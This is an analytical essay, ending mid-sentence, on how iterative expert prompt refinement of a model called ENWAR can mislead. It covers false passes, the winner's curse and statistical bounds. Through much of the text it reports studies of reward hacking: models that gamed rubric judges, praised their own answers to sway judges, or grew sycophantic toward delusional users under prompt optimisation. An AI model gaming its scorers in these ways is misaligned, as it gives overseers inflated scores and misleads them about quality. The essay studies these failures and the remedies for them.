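Only the iteration cap J guarantees that the loop ends. Without it, the loop stops only when a score exceeds τ, and a revision may not raise the score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how often revisions help when Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new versions of the instruction. Software kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of questions. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 other questions. The first rewrite often helped, since the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite made it worse.

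An expert who has read the answer carefully should do better than a small model working from four failures, but a sensible-looking change can still backfire, so it seems wise to test a new prompt before adopting it. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tried this on a logic puzzle. Testing one new prompt and rejecting it if it did worse gave no significant gain over always adopting it, but writing five new prompts and testing them all did.

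A session can also stall. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), models refined abstracts repeatedly, but most of the edits came in the first few rounds, and the text hardly changed after that. If an answer settles at a quality worth 8 points, only a scoring error will take it past 8.5 in the remaining rounds. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that in late rounds, lists of ideas become repetitive and code gets longer without meaningful change. An expert can break such a stall by adding information the model lacked, but only if the expert still has some to add.

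The loop needs a cap on rounds even if the model can decide when to stop. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before any conversation), test them and declare the work finished. This loop was very different from priming because it had no expert, rubric or threshold. The two Claude models declared the work finished in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the usual 20-round limit, and it was still adding text at round 101.

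If each round has the same chance q of passing, independently of the others, the chance of passing within J rounds is

P(pass within J rounds) = 1 − (1 − q)^J

as *Odds Law* (2026) derives for any checker with a limited number of attempts. With q at 25%, a session takes four rounds on average and passes within 20 in 99.7% of cases. With q at 1%, it passes within 20 in only 18%.

The first case matches ENWAR's average of four cycles even though the revisions have no effect in this calculation, so the average can't show that the expert's comments improved the answers. The published session is better evidence, since the second and third answers scored higher and included things the expert had asked for. But it is only one session, and Nazar and colleagues presumably chose it as an illustration.

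### Passing by mistake

Raising the cap on rounds makes a pass more likely, but it also gives bad answers more chances to get through. Suppose that every answer in a session is bad and that the judge mistakenly passes a bad answer 5% of the time, independently in each round. The chance of at least one false pass is then 19% in four rounds (1 − 0.95⁴) and 64% in 20.

Most sessions also produce some good answers, so an operator needs to know what share of the accepted answers is good. This depends on three numbers: the share p of drafts that are good, the chance t that the judge passes a good one, and the chance f that the judge passes a bad one. The share of accepted answers that are good is

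p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

*Odds Law* puts this more simply, saying that a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is good by t/f. With t at 90% and f at 5%, that factor is 18, whatever the odds were before. The table shows the same judge's results over 20 rounds with different supplies of drafts.

| Good drafts | Sessions that end in a pass | Accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 95% |
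| 20% | 99% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 49% |
| 1% | 70% | 15% |
| none | 64% | 0% |

When 5% of drafts are good, most sessions pass, but about half of the accepted answers are bad. As good drafts become rarer, the pass rate falls much more slowly than the quality of accepted answers, so a high pass rate is poor evidence of quality.

More rounds don't improve the last column. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that when a model retries until an answer passes, the accepted answer is equally likely to be wrong whether it passes on the first attempt or the fiftieth. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance that a capped loop ends with a correct answer as the middle column multiplied by the last. More attempts can push the middle column towards 100%, but the chance of ending with a correct answer can't exceed the last column.

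These formulas treat all cases as equally hard. When they aren't, late passes deserve less trust than early ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this with programming problems. They had models write at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a standard test, and accepted those that passed the test's own checks. They then used a much larger set of hidden checks to find which accepted programs were correct. For a problem that required returning only the positive numbers from a list, one accepted program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. The standard checks missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

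The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so the problems still unsolved after many attempts were mostly hard ones, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also scored each correct program as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

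An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Half of the cases are easy, and 50% of their drafts are good. The rest are hard, and only 1% of their drafts are good. The judge is the same as in the table. Of the answers accepted in the first round, 86% are good, but this share falls to 19% in the tenth round because nearly all the easy cases have already passed.

Stroebl and colleagues had the model try again without feedback, whereas in priming the expert's comments should raise the share of good drafts from round to round. Better drafts could offset the effect or even reverse it. But a session that passes in round 15 probably involved a hard case or an unhelpful expert, so someone should look at its answer again.

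### Asking the judge again

The 19% and 64% figures also assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. An error that looks plausible once will often look plausible again. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, fooled at least six of eight model judges. If a judge tends to miss the same fault each time, the chance of at least one false pass grows more slowly than the formula predicts. A second reading by the same judge is also less useful, since the expert who overlooked the wrong bearing in ENWAR's final answer could easily overlook it again.

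More judges may not help either. Iyengar works out that a majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable than a single verdict if it increases false passes by a larger factor than correct ones. For example, if one judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and a panel passes 95% and 40%, t/f falls from 3 to about 2.4. In Iyengar's data, model judges had this problem on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

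The remedy is to use a judge that makes different mistakes. For ENWAR, software could compare the beam, powers and bearings in a report with the sensor data, and would have a good chance of catching errors that a tired reader misses.

### Why a high score is usually too high

So far we have treated each answer as either good or bad. When answers are scored from 0 to 10, a judge may be right that an answer is decent and still score it too high. We define an answer's true quality as the average score that many competent experts would give it using the same rubric. One expert's score is that average plus an error, which can be positive or negative.

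Suppose the answers in a session have a true quality with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, and the rating error also has a standard deviation of 1. Both follow a bell curve. An answer then scores 9.1, which is 2.1 above the mean. It could be an excellent answer, or a fairly good one with a lucky score. The best estimate is

expected quality = mean + (score − mean) · v / (v + e)

where v is the variance of quality and e is the variance of the rating error. Here they are equal, so half of the 2.1 points counts as quality and the other half as luck. The expected quality is 8.05, below the threshold of 8.5. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the chance that the answer's true quality exceeds 8.5 is about 26%.

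This is regression to the mean, and it applies to any noisy score that stands out from the rest. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rating error for ENWAR. Other assumptions give quite different results for the same score of 9.1:

| Assumption | Expected quality | Chance that it exceeds 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality 7, rating error 1 | 8.05 | 26% |
| A second expert also gives 9.1, independently | 8.40 | 43% |
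| Rating error 0.5 | 8.68 | 66% |
| Comments have raised mean quality to 8.5 | 8.80 | 66% |

The last row matters most for priming. If the comments are useful, the third answer comes from a better set of answers than the first, so a high score is easier to believe. The rise to 7.3 and then 9.1 fits that explanation. A careful expert may also have a rating error well below 1.

The stopping rule makes the problem worse. Under the assumptions in the first row, the scores are right on average over all answers, because generous errors cancel harsh ones. But the loop stops only at scores above 8.5, and those scores are on average 1.1 points too high. The loop tends to continue after a harsh error, so the score that ends the session and goes into the record tends to be a generous one.

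Someone else can correct this by scoring the accepted answer again without seeing the first score. The second score played no part in deciding when to stop, so it is as likely to be too harsh as too generous. To measure how good its accepted answers are, a team should report the average of the second scores only.

### Scores on the cases used for revision

Even if the accepted answer is good, the session shows only that the prompt produced one good answer, on a case the expert had been discussing with the model for several rounds. The same prompt might do worse on a second try. Drawing ten more answers to the same case would show how often the prompt works there. But an operator needs it to work on other cases, and those ten answers would provide no evidence about a different street, a different broken sensor or a car that doesn't need a handover.

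Cases that helped to shape a prompt can't give a fair estimate of how well it works. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains this for researchers who try several prompts on the same labelled texts. The prompt with the highest score is probably better than average, but chance has probably also raised its score on those particular texts. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It doesn't depend on any training, and comparing questionnaires in the same way would cause the same problem.

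Hu and Tang used 16, 64 or 256 questions to choose between instructions, and reused the same questions in every round of a loop. With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

They found the same problem in GEPA, the automatic prompt optimiser. The table shows how many percentage points GEPA improved a program by when it chose among its prompts using 16 validation questions.

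| Task | Gain on the 16 questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

The optimiser improved performance on TREC, but by only half as much as it reported. On GSM8K, where the model started at 95%, it reported a gain when performance had fallen slightly. The paper that introduced GEPA reports results on separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on its published gains.

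A change can look like an improvement even when it does harm. Suppose a rewrite really lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The rewrite will appear to help about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about 2.6 points in those cases. A log that records only accepted changes would show steady progress even if every change lowered accuracy in this way.

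ENWAR's loop involves less selection in one respect, because the expert doesn't choose the best of several prompts. But each session uses one case instead of 16, and an expert's rating may be noisier than checking an answer against the key. It is therefore hard to guess from these results how large the overstatement would be for expert priming.

Stricter acceptance rules haven't helped much. *PACE* (2026) compares a new prompt with the old one case by case and accepts it only when the evidence is strong enough. The test limits the chance of accepting any one useless change to a chosen level, such as 5%, however long the comparison runs. It doesn't limit the chance of a false acceptance across the whole session, so at 5%, 20 useless changes could still produce one false acceptance on average. Hu and Tang tried three other strict rules over whole runs, and none reliably produced a better final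 instruction than keeping whichever version scored higher. One of them, a standard significance test, lost 7 to 12 points on TREC because it rejected too many real improvements.

It is easier to leave the loop unchanged and measure its result separately. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that had not been used to choose them. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. For teams that can't set questions aside, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a statistical correction. The method repeatedly splits the available questions, using one part to choose a prompt and the other to score it. ENWAR had only about 40 expert scores, too few for either method to help much, but its researchers could have collected more.

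### Testing on fresh cases

The simplest useful test takes the finished prompt, runs it on n new cases and counts how many answers pass. Suppose all n pass. If the true failure rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for r gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Fresh cases, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
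|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single pass is very little evidence that a prompt is reliable. Even a prompt that fails in one case out of four would pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. After n passes with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

If one of the 59 cases fails, the bound rises from 5% to about 8%. To keep the bound at 5% with one failure, the team would have needed to plan for 93 cases. It can't keep adding cases until the result looks good, because that would be another loop that stops at the first favourable score.

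The cases also have to be independent. In ENWAR, 59 consecutive sets of readings cover less than 18 seconds of the same traffic at the same junction, so they would count as little more than one case. A fair sample would cover different times of day, weather and sensor faults, in roughly the proportions the system will encounter.

Nazar and colleagues don't report how often primed answers to new cases pass the rubric. We can't infer that rate from their ten sessions, even if all of them passed, because in each session the expert coached the model on the same case before it passed. Their component test used the reasoning-correctness metric instead, and we can't calculate from its 87.3% average what share of answers would score above 8.5 on the rubric.

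They nearly had the right test, though. If an expert who took no part in the priming had scored the test's 50 answers for the full set of sensors and passed them all, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 5.8%. This would have taken only slightly more scoring than the priming did.

### A guarantee for a frozen prompt

A team that wants to guarantee something about a primed model can follow these steps:

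1. Freeze the prompt, the model version, the temperature and the rubric.
2. Decide how many cases to test and what result would be acceptable.
3. Draw fresh cases at random from those that the system will meet in use.
4. Have people who did not coach the model score the answers, without knowing which prompt produced them.
5. Compute a bound and report it, whatever it is.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) provides a general method for the last step. Each answer gets a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The user chooses a measure of risk (such as the average loss), a limit α for that risk, and a small probability δ of being wrong. The method computes an upper bound on the risk of each candidate prompt and returns the prompts whose bounds are below α, if there are any. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the returned prompts keep the risk within the limit.

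With a rubric from 0 to 10, the loss could be one minus a tenth of the reward. The simplest of the bounds that Zollo and colleagues use, named after Hoeffding, is

risk ≤ average loss + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Suppose a frozen prompt averages 9.0 on 50 fresh cases. The average loss is 0.10, and with δ at 5% Hoeffding's bound adds 0.17, so the team can guarantee an average reward of only about 7.3. With 500 cases it can guarantee 8.45, still just short of the 8.5 threshold. Other bounds can be tighter. Zollo and colleagues tested a single fixed prompt for writing code in 100 trials, each with 500 validation problems. A more refined bound came much closer than Hoeffding's to the error rate on the remaining problems.

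The average score may also be the wrong thing to guarantee. A prompt that scores 9.5 on nineteen cases and 0 on the twentieth averages 9.0, but the one failure could drop a car's connection. Zollo and colleagues therefore also bound the losses in the worst cases. In one experiment, they compared 20 prompts for a chatbot and required that 92.5% of its replies stay below a toxicity limit. The prompt with the most helpful replies on average failed this requirement. One of its replies, to a question about sabotaging a roller coaster, suggested using a bomb.

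For priming, the share of answers that fail the rubric is probably the best choice, because it corresponds to the threshold. The bound from 59 clean passes is a guarantee of this kind, with α and δ both at 5%.

If the test fails, the team may revise the prompt and try again, but it will need new test cases because the old ones have become development cases. Every extra test also adds a chance of passing by luck. A team that plans for up to five tests can limit the total chance of this to 5% by allowing 1% for each. It then needs 90 passes with no failures, instead of 59, to get the same 5% bound on the failure rate.

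### Withholding doubtful answers

If the bound on the failure rate is too high to be useful, the system could withhold answers that seem doubtful and pass those cases to a person or a fixed rule. Each answer gets a confidence score, such as how often the model repeats it when asked again, and answers that score below a cut-off are withheld. Conformal methods use test cases with known results to set the cut-off so that the risk among the remaining answers stays below a target. According to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), the central assumption of conformal prediction is exchangeability, which means that the test cases and later ones could trade places without changing the statistics.

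Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much a system has to withhold. If a share μ of answers is wrong and the target is α, it must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. Take 100 reports, 24 of them wrong, and a target of 10%. Even a perfect confidence score, which picks out only wrong reports, would have to withhold about 16. That leaves 84 reports, of which eight are wrong. Real confidence scores also flag good reports, so the system has to withhold more. In Kotte's tests of extracting names from text, a model with 72 billion weights had roughly this error rate. One with 3 billion weights, the size of ENWAR's, was wrong 42% of the time and would have had to withhold at least 36%.

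Withholding a hospital letter may be practical because it can wait for a doctor. ENWAR has 300 milliseconds to respond, so its fallback would have to be automatic. That requirement is easier to meet because ENWAR's handover rule already works without the language model.

### Outside the bound

These guarantees hold only for cases like the test cases. Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another where the model made more errors than the target allowed. The risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers, and adjusting the cut-off as results came in did not fix any of these failures. ENWAR's published data come from a few recorded driving scenarios, with artificial sensor faults in place of real fog, rain and jamming. A bound computed on those cases would not cover a junction with trams or real snow on the camera.

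A team can sometimes correct for a change in conditions using unscored examples of the new inputs. Zollo and colleagues give more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs and widen the bound to allow for errors in those weights. This works only if a given input would still get the same loss. If the network operator changes the handover margin, the right answer to the same readings may change, and the old scores would then no longer apply.

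Hostile inputs are a harder case of the same problem, because attackers look for whatever the test missed. Zollo and colleagues used ordinary conversations to compute a bound on the median toxicity of a chatbot's replies, then tried the chatbot on questions that people had written to provoke it. The median on those questions was 0.00083, just above the bound of 0.00078. Their corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the actual median. It also required nearly 39,000 examples of hostile questions, and it might still not hold for a new kind of attack.

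A model also needs a new test when it changes. Zollo and colleagues note that their method works on models behind an online service if the model is "not unknowingly modified". A vendor breaks this condition by updating the model under the same name. Operators can download and keep ENWAR's main model, which avoids the problem as long as nobody replaces their copy.

Finally, the bound covers only the faults that the judge detects with the rubric. If the judge overlooks half of the bad answers, 59 clean passes limit the share of bad answers to about 10%, not 5%. If the rubric has no criterion for a certain fault, the judge may pass every answer that contains it, so the bound doesn't limit how common that fault is. More test cases would lower the bound but wouldn't fix this, just as testing more whole numbers in the HumanEval checks would never have exposed the program that mishandled decimals.

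## When the rubric score rises and quality does not

Over-optimisation means raising a measured score past the point where true quality rises with it. Priming runs this risk because every revision aims at a higher score, and some changes please the judge without improving the answer. An answer's score has three parts:

score = true quality + systematic error + random error

A second blind score corrects, on average, for the random error that lets weak answers pass by chance, but not for systematic error. If a judge gives two points too many to any report with a table, the same judge will do so again on a second reading, and following the comment "put this in a table" will inflate every later score by two points.

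A judge that overscores every answer by the same amount makes the threshold easier to pass but doesn't cause over-optimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this fact to measure over-optimisation in models trained on rubric scores. It tracks the training judge's scores alongside those of a stronger judge. A fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so a growing gap between the curves indicates that the model has learned to exploit the training judge, which researchers call reward hacking.

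### Flawed criteria, missing criteria and misled judges

A flawed criterion rewards something its author didn't intend. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wanted a script for a sports broadcast. The rubric required only that the output be a script, and the model returned Python code.

An answer loses no marks for a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer must mention that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate gets full marks, and so does a better answer that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

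Even a sound rubric can produce wrong scores if the judge is misled. Rezaei and colleagues cite models that learned during training to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often convinced the model judging relevance.

Rewriting a flawed criterion or adding a missing one can repair the rubric, but neither helps a misled judge. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks, not whether it is correct. One remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the one it will score, which cut the false-positive rate in that paper from 71.9% to 1.2%. An ENWAR expert could likewise work out the beam and the handover decision before reading the model's report.

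It isn't always clear whether the expert or the rubric is at fault. The accepted ENWAR answer justified the handover with the wrong bearing. The expert may have overlooked the error, but the rubric, read strictly, doesn't require the reasons for a handover to be true. Its correctness axis covers decisions, and its justification axis covers the choice of predictors.

The software around the judge can also fail. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an optimiser that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no ratings, so the software recorded every rating as 3 out of 5, and the average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Anyone who read the new instructions would have rejected them.

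### Essays that improved only for their judge

The closest experiment to a priming session that over-optimises is from July 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long outdated. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise college application essays and, with a different prompt, judge them. In both roles, the model received a human-written rubric with four items (conventions, depth, details and style) and two scored sample essays. In each of five rounds, the model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments as judge, then revised it as author.

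The experiment started with 23 human-written essays. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, giving four combinations and therefore 92 series of essays per model. Pan and colleagues then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays using the same rubric. Three of them scored each essay, and none saw two essays from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both kept rising only for conventions, which covers grammar and punctuation. On the other items, human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

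The gap depended on what the judge had read. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, it was not statistically significant, though with 23 series per combination the test could have missed a moderate gap. Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without history, and these scores stayed close to the human ones.

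That last result fits poorly with one of their explanations, that author and judge share blind spots and drift towards essays that both overrate. The same model should also have overrated such essays when it judged them without the history. It seems more likely that the history itself inflated the scores, perhaps because the judge could see the author following its advice.

In one session in the paper's appendix, the first revision mostly paraphrased the original essay, but the judge raised its score for details from 5 to 8. Two rounds later the author returned the essay unchanged and the same score fell from 9 to 7, which must be random error.

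GPT-4 showed a smaller effect. Its judge also gave higher scores than the human raters did in the middle rounds, but the human scores were rising again by the end. This might mean stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Unlike priming, the experiment revised one essay at a time, used a model as the judge and had no threshold for stopping. An ENWAR-style loop would have stopped as soon as a score reached the threshold, possibly before the human scores fell.

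### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, but some related work uses newer ones.

Shared history can also push scores down. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score that was really a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then scored the same texts lower, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A model judge that sees a priming session's failed scores might therefore reject a good answer. Pan and colleagues' judge saw whole drafts and its own comments, which may be why its scores rose instead.

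The best evidence that revision can go on too long comes from a study on rice farming. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 turn an analysis of Japanese rice yields into advice for farmers and revise it ten times. Each time, it wrote code for further analyses and added the results. Twelve crop scientists and 14 models scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, in random order and without knowing which round each version came from.

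| | First version | Best version | Tenth revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (revision 3) | 2.64 |
| Model judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (revision 4) | 5.18 |

The crop scientists scored the last version lower than the first, but the model judges scored it higher. A team that relied on the models and compared only the first and last versions would have concluded that ten revisions helped. The models' scores did peak at nearly the right version, so the team could have used them to decide when to stop.

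Claude was only told to keep improving the advice and never received a score, so this decline is not over-optimisation in the strict sense. A priming session that ends after three or four answers would avoid most of the decline, but one that runs to the cap of 20 might not.

### A human expert as the judge

ENWAR's judge was a human expert, so there was no model judge to exploit and there were no shared weights to give the judge and the model the same blind spots. These are good reasons to expect less over-optimisation than Pan and colleagues found.

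But the expert had read the earlier drafts and written the comments that the model was following. Someone who asks for eight headings and gets them may reward the model for following instructions as well as for the quality of the report. Fluent reasons can also persuade a busy reader who doesn't check every number, which may have happened with the wrong bearing.

The rice study shows that blind experts can reward unsupported content too. Later versions of the advice increasingly covered costs, although the data contained no cost figures. The crop scientists gave the last version 4.5 out of 7 for cost consideration, far above its overall score of 2.64. They may have applied the criterion correctly, since it covered whether the advice addressed economic factors, not whether the figures had any basis. In that case the criterion was flawed, and a more careful expert would have given the same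 score.

No published study appears to have tested whether an expert who coaches a model comes to overrate its answers. To test this, a second expert could score every answer from the sessions, in random order and without seeing the comments. If the coach were just more lenient, the gap between the two experts' scores would be about the same in every round. A gap that grew from, say, 0.2 points on first answers to 1.2 on accepted ones would suggest over-optimisation. Part of that growth would be luck, because sessions tend to end when the coach happens to score generously, so the coach should also rescore the answers some weeks later. For ENWAR's ten sessions, this would take about 80 more scores.

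One could also plant errors in reports to test the expert. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives model judges known biases, to study how training comes to exploit them. Biases are hard to plant in a person, but giving the expert a well-written report with a wrong bearing would show whether they check bearings.

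### How far a few attempts can move the answers

ENWAR's sessions averaged four cycles, which seems too few for much over-optimisation. When the attempts are independent answers to the same prompt, there is an exact limit on how much picking the best one can optimise for the score.

If we rank all the answers a model could give by the judge's score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, then picking the highest-scoring of n answers multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, answers at the very top become four times as likely, and those at the median are half as likely.

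The Kullback–Leibler divergence sums up this shift in one number. It takes the logarithm of the factor by which each answer became more likely, and averages it over the answers that the judge picks:

shift = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The shift is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72. It is at most 0.64 nats for n = 4 (a typical factor of 1.9) and at most 2.05 nats for n = 20 (a typical factor of 7.7). Tied scores make the shift smaller.

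Picking the best of n attempts can make any given answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single attempt. If a strange answer that exploits the judge comes up once in 10,000 attempts, picking the best of 20 will return it at most once in 500 times. The same limit applies to returning the first answer that passes within 20 attempts.

A small shift can still do harm if the judge misranks the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, in reinforcement learning, errors among the highest-scoring answers matter far more than errors elsewhere. The same is true of picking the best of n answers. The table compares two invented judges, one that reverses the order within the better half of the answers and one that does so within the worse half. Both rank the remaining answers correctly. The last two columns give the average true rank of the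 chosen answer, where 100 is the best.

| Answers to pick from | Shift in nats | Rank according to the judge | True rank, better half reversed | True rank, worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 | 66 | 78 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 95 | 55 | 95 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99 | 51 | 99 |

When the better half is reversed, quality improves at first, then falls almost back to where it started, while the judge's scores rise steadily. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this pattern for trained reward models in 2023. Li and colleagues summarise that study as showing that measured and true reward diverge predictably as optimisation continues.

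For priming, the judge therefore needs to be most accurate near or above the threshold. Scoring an answer 9.1 when it deserves 8.1 matters far more than scoring one 2.4 when it deserves 3.4.

### Why a revised prompt escapes the limit

The limit assumes that every answer comes from the same distribution p(y | c, w). Revising the prompt changes c, which can make an answer far more likely in one step. Suppose the expert adds, "End with the sentence 'This decision follows the policy's recommendation in full.'" The chance of that exact sentence might rise from one in a billion to nearly one, a shift of about 21 nats. Picking among answers to the original prompt would take around a billion attempts to get that sentence. The eight headings in the ENWAR session must also have caused a large shift, even though the session had only four cycles.

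A large shift is harmless if it leads to better reports. An expert normally writes a comment because it seems likely to improve the report, whereas software that revises prompts does something closer to trying hundreds of wordings to see which scores highest.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested what happens when such software works with a faulty reward. They used GEPA to revise the prompt of a Qwen3 model without changing the model's weights. In one task, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases, then list every reason why a link might be invalid. The judge read the whole response, so honest criticism could lower the score. In another task, the model earned more reward for agreeing with users' delusional ideas, but only if those users trusted AI uncritically.

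Revising the prompts generally increased exploitation and lowered the true reward, which Biddulph and Carroll measured separately. So over-optimisation can happen without changing the weights. In these runs, though, the researchers had told the model that wrote the prompts to look for exploits, because it had seemed reluctant to suggest them. An expert who wants good reports wouldn't ask for exploits, but might still reward one without recognising it.

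### Exploited rubrics in reinforcement learning

Much more evidence on rubrics comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own fixed rubric. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models checked which criteria the answers actually met.

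With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the last check. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, all of which a human expert in a hurry could easily make. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or were just roughly on the right topic.

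A stronger judge didn't solve the problem of missing criteria. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

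Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' content was responsible. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria that check whether the answer is true or penalise what shouldn't be there. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. ENWAR's rubric does penalise repetition and invalid decisions, but in most of the comments the expert asked for additions: more objects, more detail and eight headings.

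These faults probably also occur with priming, because they come from the rubric and the judge. The size of their effects doesn't carry over, because the medical training went through 12,519 questions five times, with several answers to each, while ENWAR's experts scored about 40 answers in total.

### Remedies

Several remedies change the rubric while the model trains. Li and colleagues found that with a fixed rubric, the model's win rate against reference answers from GPT-4.1 peaked around step 100 of 300 and then declined. Adding two general rules against exploits delayed the decline until about step 220. Their method compares the highest-scoring answer with the reference answer at each step. If the high score comes from an exploit, a model rewrites the criterion or adds a ban, and any answer that breaks a ban gets zero reward. With this method, the win rate was still rising at step 300.

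People who checked the method's decisions about exploits agreed with 99.1% of them when the judge had a reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it didn't. The zero-reward rule worked better than a plain average.

Rezaei and colleagues compare answers from the current model with those from an earlier version and turn the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. Zhang and colleagues instead refine the rubric before training by asking a model what distinguishes two excellent answers. On health questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with rubrics refined on several varied pairs of answers.

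Refining the rubric before a session suits priming better, because the rubric has to stay fixed once the session starts. An expert could write one excellent handover report, find a flawed one that would score nearly as well, and add a criterion that distinguishes the two.

Because people can read a prompt, they can look for exploits in it. Biddulph and Carroll found that prompts which often led to exploits usually described them in plain language. When a model deleted those passages, exploitation fell and the true reward rose, without retraining. However, the model had been told which exploit to look for, and in rare cases a prompt encouraged one only indirectly. Before a primed model is put into use, a second expert could still check whether each instruction would improve the report if nobody were scoring it.

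## How reward-model training and RLHF differ, part by part

Nazar and colleagues write that RLHF inspired priming, and both procedures begin with people judging a model's answers. In priming, the prompt is edited in response to the expert's judgement. RLHF uses people's judgements to train a second model, which then scores answers in place of people while training changes the first model's weights.

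### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF usually starts from comparisons instead of scores. A person reads several answers to one prompt and ranks them, and software has to turn thousands of these rankings into a number for each answer. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer y has a reward r(y), and that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

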